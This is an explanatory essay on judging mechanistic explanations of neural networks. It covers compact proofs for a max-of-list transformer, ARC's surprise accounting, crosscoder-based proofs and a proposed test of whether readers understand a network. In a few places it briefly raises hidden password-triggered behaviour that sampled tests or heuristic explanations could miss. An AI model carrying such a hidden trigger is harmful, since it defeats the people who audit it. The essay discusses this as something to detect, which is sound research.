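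The networks pay more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. The number 40 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as 39. One proof uses only a little of this description. It checks lists that contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For the list 5, 12, 40, 9, these simpler lists include 5, 5, 40, 9 and 12, 12, 40, 9. If the network is right on all the simpler lists made from the original, it must also be right on the original, because attention takes a weighted average of its inputs.

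Other proofs use the fact that a number's share of attention depends almost entirely on its size and hardly at all on the last number in the list. They can therefore replace a table of 4,096 attention scores with a list of 64 sizes and a limit on the error.

Each proof consists of a mathematical argument that a certain calculation gives a valid limit for any network of this design, and the calculation itself, carried out for a particular network. The argument is short compared with the calculation, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. They wrote 102 versions of the proof. For each, they also estimated how many values one would still have to measure to know the network's behaviour completely if the proof's assumptions were true.

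| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Values left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every list | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Pairs of numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Pairs of numbers, with attention reduced to size | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first and loses less than five percentage points. With as much work as the second proof takes, the first method could check about four lists.

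### Do shorter proofs show understanding?

Gross and colleagues found that proofs with fewer unexplained values tended to be shorter. This is partly true by construction, since such proofs have less to calculate. Their comparisons between proofs of similar length are better evidence. The third proof in the table uses a trick that relies on knowing which quantities barely vary. Without that trick, the guarantee falls from 70.2 to 34.9 percent for about the same amount of computation. The guarantees were also better for networks whose attention actually depended almost entirely on size. In the clearest case, this dependence explained 41 percent of the variation between networks.

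The team couldn't shorten the copying part much, and they also understood it least. There is less evidence that finding a short proof teaches anyone something new. The team first worked out the mechanism with ordinary methods and then wrote the proofs, which by their own account led to no qualitatively new insights. They did learn some details. For example, replacing one part of the network with its average barely changed the guarantee, so that part can't depend much on the last number. The task is also very simple, although they checked the approach on another 604 networks with other list lengths.

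The biggest obstacle was noise. After one removes the main pattern from the attention scores, what remains looks almost random, and Gross told Filan he thinks the network does better without it. But a proof still has to account for it. Suppose 100 errors of plus or minus 0.01 add up. If the signs are random, the total will typically be around 0.1, but a proof has to allow for a total of 1 unless it rules out all the signs being the same. This gap grows quickly when errors pass through several matrices in a row. The slides *Guarantees Driven Mechanistic Interpretability* give an example where a crude method limits the error to about 2,700 and a better one that takes a similar amount of computation limits it to 5.7.

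A circuit test typically replaces the rest of the network with its average activations, while a proof in effect replaces it with whatever would do the most damage, much like the adversary in parameter decomposition.

The slides also conclude that researchers who fail to shorten a proof lack understanding. That seems too strong, because Gross and colleagues themselves suspect that there is often no short reason why noise stays small. If they are right, someone could understand a network's whole mechanism and still have no short proof that it works.

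### Later work on compact proofs

Yip and colleagues used the same approach to prove their loose limits for addition networks. In the 2025 interview, Gross described projects that fine-tune networks to suppress the noise until proofs become possible. This might work, but the proof would then be about the fine-tuned network.

Another project tries to use a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reads the activations of all layers at once, to prove how well a network performs. The proof first calculates how well the network would do if the crosscoder described it perfectly, then puts an upper bound on the crosscoder's error. It propagates the error through the network once for each feature instead of once for each piece of data, and checks how much each pair of features interferes. With 16,384 features there are about 134 million pairs, far fewer than the number of tokens in a large training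 set.

This would directly test whether people can understand features one at a time. If the pairs hardly interact, the proof stays short. If some interact strongly, the guarantee gets weaker or the proof gets longer, and researchers know which pairs to examine. Training time for the crosscoder doesn't count towards the proof's length, because Gross counts only the time needed to check a proof, not to find it.

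In 2025 Ayonrinde and Jaburi called compact proofs a promising way to evaluate explanations, but wrote that nobody yet knew how to get useful guarantees for much larger models.

### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the original project, thinks provable guarantees won't work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes using heuristic explanations instead, in which one assumes there is no pattern until someone points one out. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but if one treats the digits as random, one tenth is the obvious estimate. For a network that finds the largest of four numbers, this kind of reasoning gives estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the limits from the proofs are.

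To grade such explanations, ARC adds up two amounts of surprise:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

ARC's example is a circuit with eight yes-or-no inputs. Its top and bottom halves each have seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates scattered among them, and a final OR gate combines their outputs. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. If each output were a coin flip, this result would carry 256 bits of surprise.

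| What the explanation points out | Bits for the explanation | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

It takes one bit to specify that the last gate is an OR rather than an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so each of the 256 outputs now has a surprise of only log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits. The pattern of NOT gates makes the two halves tend to disagree, which raises the chance of TRUE to 78 percent. Given the last pattern, the bottom half is the exact negation of the top half, just as "NOT a OR NOT b" is the negation of "a AND b". One of the two halves is therefore always true, so the final OR always outputs TRUE and no surprise is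 left.

The two terms correspond to the length of a proof and the tightness of its guarantee. Both are measured in bits, as in a two-part code, so one can add them and use the total to rank any two explanations. The total can still be misleading while one is building an explanation. The pattern of NOT gates accounts for 15 of the 23 bits in the full explanation, but noticing it lowers the total by less than a tenth of a bit. Someone who kept only patterns that clearly lowered the total might have stopped at 107 bits.

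Heuristic explanations are also less certain than proofs, because their estimates can be wrong if a network has a pattern that nobody has noticed, such as a special response to a password. The total number of bits depends on the choice of code, since counting an OR gate as one bit assumes that AND and OR were equally likely.

Surprise accounting sensibly does not require a short explanation of memorised facts. If a network has memorised a list of phone numbers, ARC would accept a lookup table as a good enough explanation, provided no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

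### A practical test

A computer can check a compact proof or add up surprise without a person understanding anything. To find out whether a description explains a network to people, one also has to see what they can do with it. A practical test could have four parts:

1. A reader predicts the network's behaviour on inputs that nobody had looked at when they wrote the description.
2. The reader predicts what will happen when someone ablates or changes parts of the network, including what will stay the same.
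3. The reader makes an intended change to the network without unwanted side effects.
4. Similar readers try the same tasks with a control description of the same length.

The reader may not run the network, and the researchers should fix the reader's time and background knowledge beforehand.

For the second part, Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a useful criterion called completeness. A circuit and the whole network should still behave alike after someone removes any given set of parts from both. Suppose two parts of a network can each do the same job, and a proposed circuit includes only one of them. The circuit might predict the network's ordinary behaviour perfectly, but if someone removes that part from both, the circuit stops working while the network continues to work.

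Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish an explanation that gives the right outputs from one whose steps match the network's activations at each layer. They argue on philosophical grounds that it would be almost miraculous for an explanation to predict those activations well and still be wrong about the mechanism. One of their examples of a good match is Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition, but its middle step later turned out to be wrong. So even an explanation that fits well should be tested on cases like the ones that distinguished the Clock from the Pizza.

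The control matters because a weak comparison can make almost any description look good. Researchers often test a sparse autoencoder by replacing a layer's activations with its reconstruction of them. A reply to Bushnaq gives an example in which the model's prediction error is 2 normally, 3 with the reconstruction, and 13 with all the activations set to zero. The autoencoder therefore recovers 91 percent of the error that zeroing adds. However, Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the autoencoders available when he wrote usually made a model about as bad as one trained with less than a tenth of the computing power.

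One could compare the description with an equally long piece of a compressed weight file. A list of the network's answers to common inputs would be harder to beat, because a reader could predict those answers by looking them up. Another control is to apply the method that produced the description to a network with random weights. The complex maps that Sutter and colleagues trained would do badly on this comparison.

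### Three descriptions put to the test

A ZIP file fails every part of the test. A reader can't predict anything from it without unpacking and running it, and changing a byte is more likely to corrupt the file than to produce the intended edit.

A distilled model may pass the first part on some tasks if the reader can run the student. DistilGPT-2 would do fairly well on sentences about years and badly on sentences about who received the keys. A student is less useful for predicting the effects of interventions, since ablating a head can do much more damage in the student than in the teacher. Editing the student doesn't change the teacher.

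A good circuit account can predict a model's errors. Gao and colleagues used their circuit for closing brackets to predict correctly that the model would make mistakes on very long lists. But the same search also found a fairly small circuit for Drori's absurd task, which serves as a control. A small, accurate circuit is therefore weak evidence of an explanation until someone has also tested its predictions about interventions.

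The third part also needs a control. The emoticon edit by Bushnaq and colleagues worked, but ordinary training made the same change with fewer side effects. The edit is therefore evidence that they understood the part they edited, but not that using this understanding was the best way to make the change.

### What the test can miss

A proof can be short and still explain very little. For example,

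2⁶⁷ − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

Anyone given the two factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1 can multiply them to prove that it isn't prime. But the multiplication doesn't explain why the number has these factors or how someone could have found them. A compact proof about a network could also contain numbers that are easy to check but unexplained, because its compactness depends only on how long it takes to check. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention a more extreme case, zero-knowledge proofs, which can convince someone that a statement is true without giving them any understanding of why.

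The tasks for readers would rule out many such proofs. Someone who knows only that a network is at least 95 percent accurate can't tell which lists it gets wrong or how to correct it. But a reader with detailed enough instructions could predict what the network does and edit it by rote, like the student who memorised a logic proof. Asking questions that the description's writers didn't anticipate would make this harder.

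Even then, a sample of questions could easily miss rare behaviour, such as a dangerous response to one particular password. If someone could find a proof that covers every input, it could rule this out.

The test is also too strict for some explanations. A 17th-century scholar who read a basic account of combustion engines could not answer most questions about a particular Corolla, but would still have learned how a car can move.
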